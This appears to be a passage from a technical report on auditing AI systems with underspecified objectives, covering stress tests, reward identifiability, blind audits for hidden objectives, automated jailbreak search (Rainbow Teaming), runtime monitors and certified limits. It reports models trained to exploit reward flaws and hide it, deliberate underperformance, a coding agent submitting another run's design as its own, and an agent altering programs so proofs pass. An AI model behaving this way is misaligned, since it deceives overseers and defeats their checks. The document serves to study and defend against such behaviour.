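| Evaluator that scores drafts | The bank's risk team | Ends the certificate |
| Descriptor: length, tone and remedy offered | The bank's risk team | Suspends releases until the team retests the recognition of unfamiliar drafts |
| Selection rule that chooses which drafts to vary | Developers, with the risk team's approval | Requires new test runs |
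| Prompts | Developers; the generator may propose edits but cannot apply them | Requires the fixed tests again |
| Memory | The generator, up to 50 entries | Certificate stands; the auditor reads all entries monthly |
| Language model | The outside vendor | Suspends the certificate until the fixed tests pass |
| Permissions and logs | The bank's security team | Ends the certificate |

The vendor is on the list because, as Lee and colleagues observe, a system owner may not control an outside supplier's model updates. Qualixar OS treats the evaluator similarly to this table, keeping its judges' settings frozen until a human approves a change.

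The middle column has to describe what the software permits, not what the bank's policy allows. An auditor can check this by trying to change each protected file with the generator's credentials. The auditor should also look for indirect edits, because a generator that cannot change the evaluator's code may still be able to add examples to a file the evaluator reads.

Memory is the weakest row because the generator may write there freely, and an entry such as "customers respond well to cash offers" can shift its drafts as much as a new prompt would. The auditor can read all fifty entries, but reading them does not reveal their combined effect. The auditor can measure that effect by running the fixed tests twice each month, once with the current memory and once with the memory from when the certificate began.

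## Finding out what a system with an underspecified objective pursues

Like the two letter classifiers that both score 96%, two reply generators could pass the bank's fixed tests equally well, one by learning to inform customers and the other by learning to write whatever tired clerks will approve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of language models, describes the more general problem that scores can rise while the qualities they are meant to measure remain uncertain.

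### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Developers take held-out data from the same source as the training data and reserve them for testing. If the pipeline selects models only by that score, arbitrary choices determine which model the developers get.

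The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The first weeks of data are enough to estimate only that difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.7 with D = 2 and β = 0.3 with D = 10. In the standard model, about 4.5% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, and about 30% in the second. In their simulation of this kind, two models fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

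The same pattern appeared in image recognition, among 50 copies of a classifier called ResNet-50 trained with identical code and data but different random seeds. On the standard test the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The average fell because pixelated pictures are harder to classify, but the wider spread shows that training had left the copies' behaviour on them partly to chance. A copy's standard score was also a poor guide to its score on corrupted pictures, so picking the copy with the best standard score wouldn't have helped.

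Medical models behaved similarly. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of their last training stage, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. There were only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for sample size (p = 0.007).

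D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test to expose such differences, and all three would work on the bank's letter classifier. A stratified test compares the classifier's accuracy on letters from the web form with its accuracy on letters sent by post. A shifted test uses letters from a week when the web form was down. A contrastive test removes the traces of the web form from one complaint and checks whether the label changes. It gives the most direct evidence here because nothing else about the letter changes.

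An auditor can ask the developer to retrain the system several times with different seeds and compare the copies on stress tests. For a large model, repeating only the last training stage may be affordable. Agreement among the copies is weak evidence, because they are only a few of the models the pipeline could have produced. If the copies differ widely, each retrained version needs its own stress tests, even if neither the code nor the score has changed. The stress tests also cover only the situations that someone has thought to include.

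### Two rewards behind one behaviour

A stress test can show that two systems differ without showing what either of them optimises. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer this from an agent's behaviour, in the form of a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step. The basic obstacle, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, is that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that assigns the same number to every step makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any record an auditor could collect.

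Suppose an auditor tests a delivery robot in a paved yard with no flower beds. The auditor can't tell whether the robot has learned a reward that penalises driving over flower beds or one that depends only on how many squares it crosses.

| Learned reward | Each paved square | Each flower bed | Short route: 3 paved squares, 1 bed | Detour: 8 paved squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −1 | −10 | −13 | −8 |
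| Hasty | −1 | −1 | −4 | −8 |

Both rewards give −1 for every square in the yard, so they favour the same routes, and no number of test runs there can distinguish them. The robots behave differently in a garden, where the careful one detours around the flowers and the hasty one drives through them.

The ambiguity can matter even when the robot encounters nothing new. Suppose it must choose between a lift and the stairs, and the lift in the test building is prompt half the time. A steady reward gives 4 for any lift ride. A punctual reward gives 10 for a prompt ride and −2 for a late one, which averages 4 in this building. Both rewards give 3 for the stairs, so a robot with either one takes the lift. In a building where nine in ten rides are late, the lift still averages 4 under the steady reward but only 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 under the punctual one, so a robot with the punctual reward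 takes the stairs.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected value in the new one. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends, as the punctual reward does.

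They also show that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour where the system will run. An auditor who certifies the robot only for the test building, with its lift unchanged, therefore doesn't need to know which reward is the real one. A certificate for other buildings needs more evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining data sources with different ambiguities narrows the set of possible rewards. Asking the robot whether it prefers a prompt ride to a late one would immediately distinguish the two lift rewards, because the steady robot is indifferent.

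These results apply in the limit of infinite data, as do those in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An audit with a few hundred test runs leaves at least as many possible reward functions that it cannot rule out as infinite data would.

### When the developer chooses the wrong target

In the robot examples, the uncertainty is about the learned objective. The coded objective can also be a poor match for the intended one, and then a system that learns its task perfectly still does the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Science* in 2019, and Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) retell the case as a lesson for auditors in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

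The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money had historically gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

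Some invented figures show why a fairness test could miss this. Suppose hospitals spend $1,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $750 on Black patients. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four then both cost $3,000, and an algorithm that predicts $3,000 for each is exactly right. A test that compares the errors in predicted cost between the two groups would show no difference. To find the problem, an auditor has to compare the health of patients with the same predicted cost, using health data that the algorithm was not designed to predict.

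Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who selected the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why they thought the stand-in represented the real goal. They anticipate the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others, and reply that the objective is already a policy choice. Without settling that dispute, an auditor can rank the same patients by cost and by one or two measures of illness, and report how many people gain or lose a place. The measures of illness are stand-ins too, so the comparison can't produce the correct list. But if it shows a change as large as the one from 17.7% to 46.5%, the hospital needs to justify its choice of target.

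### Verifying values with a short test

If somebody can write the intended objective down as a reward function, a few questions may be enough to check a system against it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a check to a driving test. They count a robot with policy π′ as aligned, to within ε, if

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V* is the best total reward achievable from that state and V^π′ is what the robot achieves, both measured by the human's reward. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

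Their exact test rests on two assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always picks actions that maximise some reward of its own. That reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot share, such as the number of paved squares and flower beds crossed. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. For each state, find the best actions and the worse ones according to the human's reward.
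2. For each pair of a better and a worse action, subtract the expected feature totals of the worse from those of the better. This gives a list of numbers, one per feature.
3. Multiply each number by the robot's own weight for that feature and add up the results. The robot passes if the sum is positive for every pair.
4. Drop any pair whose result follows from the others.

In the garden, the detour is the better choice. It crosses 8 paved squares and no flower beds, while the short route crosses 3 paved squares and 1 flower bed, so the difference is 5 paved squares and −1 flower beds. The careful robot's weights of −1 and −10 give the detour an advantage of −5 + 10 = 5, so it prefers the detour and passes. The hasty robot's weights of −1 and −1 give −5 + 1 = −4, so it prefers the short route and fails. A robot that weighted flower beds at −7 would also pass, although its reward differs from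 the human's. A finite test can succeed even though there are infinitely many possible rewards, because it only has to establish that the robot prefers the right things.

The auditor can get the same information without reading the weights by asking which of the two routes the robot prefers. In Brown and colleagues' island example, where a robot must reach a goal without entering the water, two questions of this kind were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. Watching what the robot does gives weaker evidence, because a robot that picks a good action in some state may be choosing at random between good and bad ones, and could pick a bad one next time. Brown and colleagues therefore treat tests based only on actions as approximations that will pass some misaligned robots.

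They also prove that two tests can cover an infinite family of environments that share the same states and reward. The tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it, which is far more than an ordinary auditor can do.

In a driving simulator, where a program with a known reward stood in for the human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time. The pilot was small, but it suggests that the method is much less accurate when the tester's own values are hard to determine.

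The assumptions are doubtful for the bank's generator. Nobody has a list of features whose weighted sum is its objective, and a language model may not consistently maximise any one reward. The proofs also assume that a system's answers match its behaviour, so a robot that answered like the careful one but drove like the hasty one would pass.

### Blind audits for hidden objectives

Researchers test whether auditors can uncover a concealed objective by training a model to have one and asking auditors to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also reports that in a similar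 test by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Four teams are a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. AuditBench replaces the teams with a software agent that can repeat the game hundreds of times. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B.

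The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that the target had a planted behaviour but not which one. After a fixed amount of work it listed ten guesses, and a third model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of target and tools got 16 runs.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
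| Having the target continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best techniques gave no improvement when the investigator had to think up the prompts itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the investigator never tried it. Access to a model's internal signals didn't reliably help either. Tools that read or alter these signals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and evasive answers, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

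The method used to train a behaviour into the model affected the investigator's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and evasive answers, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and KTO.

These detection rates limit how much a clean audit can reduce the chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit finds it 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden objective falls only from 10% to about 8%. With a detection rate of 58%, it falls to about 4.5%. A real audit would probably do worse than this calculation assumes, because the investigator in AuditBench knew there was something to find and was not penalized for nine wrong guesses.

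Planted objectives are useful because the researchers know the answer and can count the misses. If a method misses planted objectives, its failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that none exists. A high success rate is harder to generalize to objectives that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their training was narrow, and that such training tends to leave a compact trace inside the model. An objective that emerged over months of varied training may be more diffuse and harder to find. It could also be easier to find in one respect, because the model may not have been trained to deny it. The success rate varied more than twofold between the four training recipes, and nobody knows which recipe most resembles training in which an objective emerges unplanned.

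Every planted behaviour can also be described in a sentence, so the investigator has something definite to guess. There may be no sentence that describes what an underspecified system pursues. The classifier that relies on the web form has no hidden objective, and an investigator who looked for a secret loyalty would learn nothing about the classifier.

### Searching for failures nobody listed

MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best design in each cell of a grid, can also search for failures. Instead of fast robots it collects prompts that make a model misbehave, and the grid forces it to collect different kinds. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories, such as self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each round has four steps:

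1. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell to aim for, say fraud by role play.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell.
3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer gets the place.

The first step helps because an attack that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this borrowing between cells, the attacks succeeded less often.

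After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of human raters about as often as the raters' labels matched each other (81% against 83%). The models are now old. The search keeps whichever prompts work best, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe answers.

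People wrote the twenty labels on the grid, though not the prompts themselves. The program never searches for an attack style that is missing from the list. If it produces one by chance, it files the prompt under the label it was targeting, and an auditor who reads only the labels will overlook the new style. The search's coverage therefore depends on its descriptor, which here is the two lists of labels.

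Newer work uses finer grids, but the results still depend on which axes the researchers choose. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into 625 cells by how indirect a request is and how much authority the speaker claims. With 15,000 queries per model, they found serious failures in 370 of the 394 cells they filled for Llama-3-8B, in 146 of 227 for GPT-OSS-20B, and in none for GPT-5-Mini, where they filled 72% of the grid. They interpreted the GPT-5-Mini result as strong robustness, but every attack method they tried on that model, including random prompting, peaked at exactly 0.50 on their harm scale, which could reflect how the judges score refusals. A model that fails only when users write in Welsh could also look safe on this grid, because neither axis records the language.

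Covering more of the same grid can't fix this, and it doesn't even rule out a severe failure inside the grid. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities and repaired each cell that their search reached. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity. They show that a guarantee about the worst case requires knowing how far any possible attack lies from a tested one and how quickly severity can change over that distance. Nobody has a trustworthy measure of either for ordinary language.

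The method can still reveal real faults. Shihab and Afrin also searched for ways to fool Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. They tried five kinds of edit, each at five sizes. They found 44 cases in which padding a solution with confident "verification" steps raised its average score even though its answer had become wrong. When they used the lowest step score instead of the average, they found only one such case. They didn't need a theory of the scorer's objective to find these cases, but they had chosen padding as one of the five kinds of edit to test.

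An auditor of the bank's generator could run such a search twice with unrelated descriptors, once using the topic and tone of the complaint and once using the customer's age and language. Comparing the runs would show failures that one set of descriptors found and the other missed. Both runs could still miss the problem if the generator misstates customers' rights only when their contracts predate a change in the law.

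## Certifying fixed limits while the objective stays free

A search for failures can't show that a system will never misbehave, but an auditor can certify limits on its access and spending, and sometimes on its behaviour, whatever objective it pursues. For the delivery robot, the auditor could certify only that it never hits a wall, without determining whether it learned the careful reward or the hasty one.

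### Safe sets, invariants and fallbacks

A safe set is the set of states that somebody has declared acceptable. For the robot, it could be every state where it is not touching a wall. A robot moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away is still in the safe set but is about to leave it. To show that the robot will stay in the safe set, the auditor needs an invariant, which is a condition that, once true, stays true after every step. If every state that meets the invariant is also in the safe set, a robot that starts in a state meeting the invariant never touches a wall.

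Suppose the brakes can slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. From speed v it then needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the invariant is

distance to the wall ≥ v²/4.

At 2 metres per second, the robot must be at least 1 metre away. Nothing guarantees that a learned controller will stay within this limit, so the developer adds a runtime safeguard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture. A learned controller runs under a monitor, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the monitor predicts a violation. Here the fallback is full braking, and the monitor checks the learned controller's current command ten times a second.

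Suppose the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. If the learned controller holds that speed, the robot will be 1.1 metres away at the next check and need 1 metre to stop, so the monitor lets the command through. If the controller accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the robot will be 1.095 metres away, moving at 2.1 metres per second, and need 1.1025 metres to stop, so the monitor brakes instead. Braking preserves the invariant because it shortens the stopping distance by exactly as much as the robot travels.

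The argument doesn't depend on the robot's objective, so it holds for a careful robot, a hasty one, and one rewarded for hitting walls. It does depend on the floor and the sensors. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from the same speed, and the guarantee is false. The guarantee also fails if the sensor misses a glass wall. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* calls for perception software to report "unknown" when its operating assumptions fail, which the monitor could at least use as a signal to brake.

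### Proof-Carrying Evolution

A monitor restrains an existing controller, whereas *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit during design. Its search can propose any parameters, but it can return only a controller with a certificate that has passed a separate check. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the customer checks the proof before accepting the program.

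Their first problem is the last metre or so of a spacecraft docking. Each candidate consists of a controller and a certificate, whose mathematical forms are fixed. The controller is a matrix K that turns the craft's position and velocity, z, into thrust, u = Kz. The certificate is a matrix P that defines a number V(z) = zᵀPz, which works like a measure of how far the craft is from resting at the target. The checker tests three conditions:

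1. V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every one-second step: V(next) ≤ ρV(now), with ρ below 1.
2. Every state with V ≤ c obeys the speed limit, v² ≤ 0.2² + 0.5² × distance². This allows about 0.63 metres per second at a distance of 1.2 metres, and 0.2 at the target.
3. Every planned starting state has V ≤ c.

Since V only shrinks, a craft that starts with V ≤ c stays within that bound and obeys the speed limit at every later step. The rate of shrinkage also limits how long docking can take. In one typical design ρ is 0.772, so after 38 steps V is at most 0.772³⁸, or about 0.00005, of its starting value, which is small enough to guarantee that the craft has docked. The search tries to minimise this guaranteed number of steps.

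Each docking run could make up to 534 proposals, most of them by random mutation. Every third round, a language model received the best designs so far, with their scores, and proposed eight more, supplying about one in eight of all proposals. The checker used exact fractions and took milliseconds. Certified designs ranked ahead of uncertified ones. For each method's best run, the proof-checking program Lean also verified the certified properties.

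In the second problem, the craft pursues a target that can thrust in any direction at up to 0.01 metres per second squared. The certificate gives a radius, combining distance and relative speed, within which the pursuer eventually keeps the target. It covers every permitted sequence of thrusts, whereas a simulation can test only some. The table gives medians over about twenty runs, and lower is better in both columns.

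| Method | Docking: guaranteed steps | Pursuit: guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with mutation | 38.5 | 0.02857 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with mutation | 38 | 0.02960 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with mutation | 68.5 | 0.02986 |
| gpt-oss-120b with mutation | 95 | 0.04009 |
| Mutation alone | 152 | 0.04140 |
| Best standard classical method | 52 | 0.03388 |
| Classical certificate optimiser | 40 | 0.02862 |

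Astra and Sol beat the best standard classical method on every run of both problems. However, the standard methods choose their certificates by textbook rules, while the language models choose the controller and certificate together. Jain and colleagues therefore added a classical optimiser that picks the certificate to improve the score. On docking, they detected no difference between it and either leading model. On pursuit, it beat Sol and finished 0.2% behind Astra. Most of the models' lead came from better certificates, which a developer can get without a language model. On a third problem, controlling a spacecraft's orientation, the median result of every search was worse than that of a hand-tuned controller.

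It matters to an auditor that the guarantee doesn't depend on who proposed the design. During a pilot, a coding agent found an earlier run's best design in the project's files and submitted it as its own. The copying ruined the comparison between methods, but copying a certified controller doesn't invalidate its certificate. The checking software needs more scrutiny than the proposer does. Reviews of the pipeline found that rounding could understate a deadline by one step, and that an early version of the proof audit had accepted a proof of a false statement. The team fixed both faults.

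A developer who leaves the proof until after the design search may have no proof to show the auditor. Jain and colleagues ran the docking search with mutation alone, ranking designs by their simulated performance. When they reserved half the surviving places for certified designs, 515 of the 10,120 new designs had valid certificates. Without the reserved places, none did. They then looked for new certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the unreserved search that passed a basic stability screen, and found two. The other controllers may still be safe, since failing to find a certificate of one mathematical form doesn't prove danger.

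The proofs also apply to a simplified model that ignores how far a thruster moves the craft within each one-second step. When Jain and colleagues included that movement, all 24 designs they rechecked kept a certificate, but the guaranteed radii of the six tightest pursuit designs grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7. The radii of the other six pursuit designs grew by a factor of at most 1.55, so the first six were no longer tighter than the rest. The docking model also allows unlimited thrust. With a realistic thrust limit, 11 of 12 docking designs still had a proof that they reach the target, but that proof did not cover the speed limit. A certificate for such a craft would have to state these conditions and that nobody has proved anything about its speed between the one-second checks.

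### Limits for open-ended search

Proof-Carrying Evolution has a definite goal and tunes numbers in a fixed formula, whereas an open-ended search may have neither the goal nor the formula. Sheth and colleagues propose several constraints for open-ended searches without testing them, but other researchers have tested versions of some.

One proposal is to restrict the search to behaviours close to those already known to be safe. The nearest tests come from robots that learn many ways of walking without anyone carrying them back to the start. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022), a simulated robot chose each gait to stay inside a safe area and used a recovery policy if it strayed. In the run the paper illustrates, it left the area once and returned, while robots that chose gaits at random wandered deep into the dangerous region. *Quality-Diversity Optimisation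 on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023) applied the method to a real robot. The search runs inside a learned model of the robot, and the robot tries only controllers that the model predicts will keep it in the safe zone. This prediction gives weaker assurance than the proof about braking.

These robots stay near safe places, which is easier than staying near safe behaviours because physical distance is easy to measure. Similarity between behaviours is harder to measure, since "you are entitled to a refund" and "you are not entitled to a refund" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Small steps can also add up. If every accepted behaviour becomes a new reference point, fifty steps can take the search fifty times the permitted distance from where it began.

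Minimal criteria have a longer record. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes minimal criteria novelty search, in which a candidate can reproduce only if it meets task-specific conditions. POET applies a similar criterion when it requires a new obstacle course to be neither too easy nor too hard. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses physical conditions. It searches for varied arrangements of objects in a robot's workspace, and requires every arrangement to stay within set bounds with the objects at least 12 centimetres apart, which an auditor could check by measuring. The swarm robotics paper also describes a progressive version, in which the pass mark follows the scores of the current population and can only rise. This may help a search, but it isn't a fixed limit, so a certificate would need to record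 the pass mark in force.

Complexity budgets remain a proposal. Sheth and colleagues suggest capping how much each output may differ from the one before, so that people can keep up with the changes, but they give no measure of complexity and cite no test. A cap of 20 changed lines would let a reviewer read each update to the bank's reply generator. It would not limit the harm an update could do, because changing a single character can reverse a comparison in code, and it would still allow 1,000 changed lines over 50 updates.

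The remaining proposal is written rules. Sheth and colleagues suggest principles that hold in every context, with language models judging whether an output complies. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version in *SEVerA*, with ordinary code as the judge. Their agents rewrite their own programs, but every call to a language model carries a formal contract. The program samples up to five answers and returns one that passes the contract's checker. If none passes, it returns a fallback that a verifier has already proved compliant. The returned answer is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the contract even if the model's weights later change in any way.

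In simulated airline customer service, the same self-improving search had a violation rate of 25.5% without these limits and zero with them. With the limits, the share of requests the agent resolved also rose from 44.7% to 52.6%. This is a gain of three tasks out of 38, since 12 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks were used for training and examples. The zero violation rate is more reliable than this gain because it follows from the design if the checker is correct.

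### How the ambiguity returns in the wording

The approach works when somebody can define the harm by things a machine can measure, such as distances, speeds or requests to a payment system. An airline's booking record shows whether a ticket is refundable, so a checker can stop a forbidden refund before it happens. But the harm from a text, a program or a discovery often comes later, when somebody uses it.

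Even a simple limit can be hard to word. In another of SEVerA's tasks, an agent adds notes to an existing program to help a verifier prove it correct, but must not change the program itself. Earlier checkers compared text and missed cases where an agent had changed the program to make the proof succeed, for instance by altering a variable's starting value. Banerjee and colleagues compare the structure of the two programs instead. On one benchmark, this comparison caught violations in 8.1% of the outputs of an unconstrained Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both kinds of checker were supposed to enforce the same limit, and that limit was easy to check because the original program was available for comparison.

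The bank's generator has no such original. The bank wants the limit "No draft misinforms a customer about their rights", but checking it requires knowing every customer's rights and predicting what each reader will conclude. The bank could substitute "every draft states the deadline for an appeal", which a program can check, but a draft that states the deadline and then hints that appeals never succeed would pass. To choose between these wordings, the bank has to decide what it wants from the letters, and a fixed limit was meant to let it avoid that decision.

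Limits on discoveries are even harder to certify, because a list of forbidden findings can contain only what somebody has already thought of. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that produces a long series of scientific findings, most harmless and a few useful for making dangerous biological agents. The auditor can still certify narrower limits, for example that the system can't publish anything or order laboratory materials without approval. These limits control what the system does with a finding, and the people who give approval must judge the finding itself.

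The fallback can also be ambiguous. Stopping is safe for a slow robot in a corridor, but holding back a letter is safe only if a clerk answers the customer before the deadline.

### What limits cost the search

A limit can greatly reduce the number of novel solutions a search finds. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) used novelty search to design houses for a game. The search ended with an average of 181 novel houses when there was no minimum quality, and about 62 when the minimum was 0.1 or 0.2. Doubling the minimum made almost no difference, which suggests that novelty need not fall steadily as a limit gets stricter. Without a minimum, the population's average quality fell to 0.033, so many of the extra houses were probably useless. The limit was on quality rather than safety, so the result doesn't directly show how much a safety limit would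 reduce novelty.

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) studied a task where better policies waste fewer steps, and found that policies became fewer and less varied as they approached the best possible. A demanding limit may therefore leave a search with only a few similar policies to choose from.

Other results look more favourable. The simulated walking robot lost no performance by staying in its safe area, and even improved because of how it ranked the safe candidates. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, adding a limit need not lower an agent's score. One condition is that every output that obeys the limit must score higher than every output that breaks it. If customers give higher ratings to an agent that grants forbidden refunds, the condition fails and the limit can lower the agent's score. The theorem therefore provides little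 assurance when the objective is underspecified, because nobody can confirm that the objective agrees with the limit.

The most serious objection is that unsafe designs may be stepping stones to good ones. Searches do benefit from keeping lower-scoring solutions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), a search that kept a varied archive found a better top solution than one that pursued only the highest score, which got stuck on a local optimum. But a low-scoring design isn't necessarily unsafe, and neither result shows that a search must pass through unsafe designs. Some searches plausibly must. For example, a robot may need to try gaits that make it fall before it finds a fast one that doesn't.

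Developers can often avoid this drawback by applying the limit at release instead of throughout the search. In the experiment that produced 515 certified designs, only half the surviving places went to certified designs, so uncertified ones could still serve as stepping stones, but they could not become the final result. The physical robot likewise searched in the learned model first, then filtered its candidates before trying any of them. This works as long as testing a bad candidate harms nobody. If the bank's generator tested its drafts on real customers, the limit would have to apply to every draft.

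Ecoffet and colleagues propose, but did not run, a test of how much more effort a search needs when the search itself must avoid danger. They would give MAP-Elites one list of cells to fill with good solutions and another in which it must never find a high-scoring one. They also warn that designs can fail when they move from simulation to the real world, which matters more when unsafe candidates are tried in the simulator. To check for this, they suggest changing some of the simulator's physical constants, or rebuilding the task in a more realistic simulator, and running the finished designs again. For the delivery robot, that could be as simple as halving the braking force.

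## Assessing an archive of solutions

Halving the braking force tests one finished design. An archive-based search such as MAP-Elites, which keeps one elite per cell, can deliver 10,000 designs at once, and developers usually summarise them in two or three numbers. To check such an archive, an auditor can work in this order:

1. Freeze a copy, record its hash, and obtain the code of the descriptor and the evaluator.
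2. Recalculate the reported numbers, both on the search's own cells and on a grid the search never used.
3. Test the stored solutions again, and refile those that behave differently from their records.
4. Examine some or all of them for failures that the score does not measure, using a selection method fixed beforehand.
5. Write down the results, including whatever the audit withdrew or did not test.

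### Coverage, best score and QD-score

Suppose a developer evolves gaits for a walking robot. The score is speed in metres per second, and the descriptor is the length of the robot's steps and how high it lifts its feet. The archive has six cells and four gaits:

| | Short steps | Medium steps | Long steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low lift | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| High lift | empty | 1.2 | empty |

*Coverage* is the number of occupied cells divided by the number of all cells, here 4/6 or about 67%. The *best score* is the highest score in the archive, max f(θ) over all stored solutions θ, which is 1.4. The *QD-score* (for quality and diversity) is the sum of the elites' scores. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, write it as

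QD-score = Σ max f(θ),

where the sum runs over the cells and the maximum over the solutions θ that fall in each cell. Empty cells add nothing, so the total is 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 4.0.

Coverage, the best score and the QD-score can all rise while the archive gets worse. Two gaits that move at 0.01 metres per second would fill the empty cells and raise coverage to 100%, but nobody would use them. A gait that moves at 2.0 metres per second but often topples would replace a steadier one in the cell for long steps and low lift, raising the best score to 2.0 and the QD-score to 4.6. Because the QD-score is a sum, many weak solutions can also outweigh a few good ones. Six gaits at 0.7 metres per second give full coverage and a QD-score of 4.2, but a buyer who needs at least 1 metre per second can't use any of them, while two in the original archive were fast enough.

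Some reports rescale the scores, which makes them hard to compare. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), which evolves body shapes, converts the score f of each of 40 clusters of shapes to (f − lowest)/(highest − lowest) and averages the results. The same conversion turns the four speeds above into 0, 0.44, 1 and 0.78, which average 0.37 over the six cells. The average would still be 0.37 if all four gaits became twice as fast and the lowest and highest scores still came from the same archive, so the auditor needs the raw scores.

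### How the choice of cells changes the result

The same four gaits give different numbers on other grids, although the best score is always 1.4.

| Grid | Cells | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length and foot lift | 6 | 67% | 4.0 |
| Foot lift alone | 2 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Step length cut twice as finely, and foot lift | 12 | 33% | 4.0 |
| Leading foot, if all four gaits lead with the left | 2 | 50% | 1.4 |

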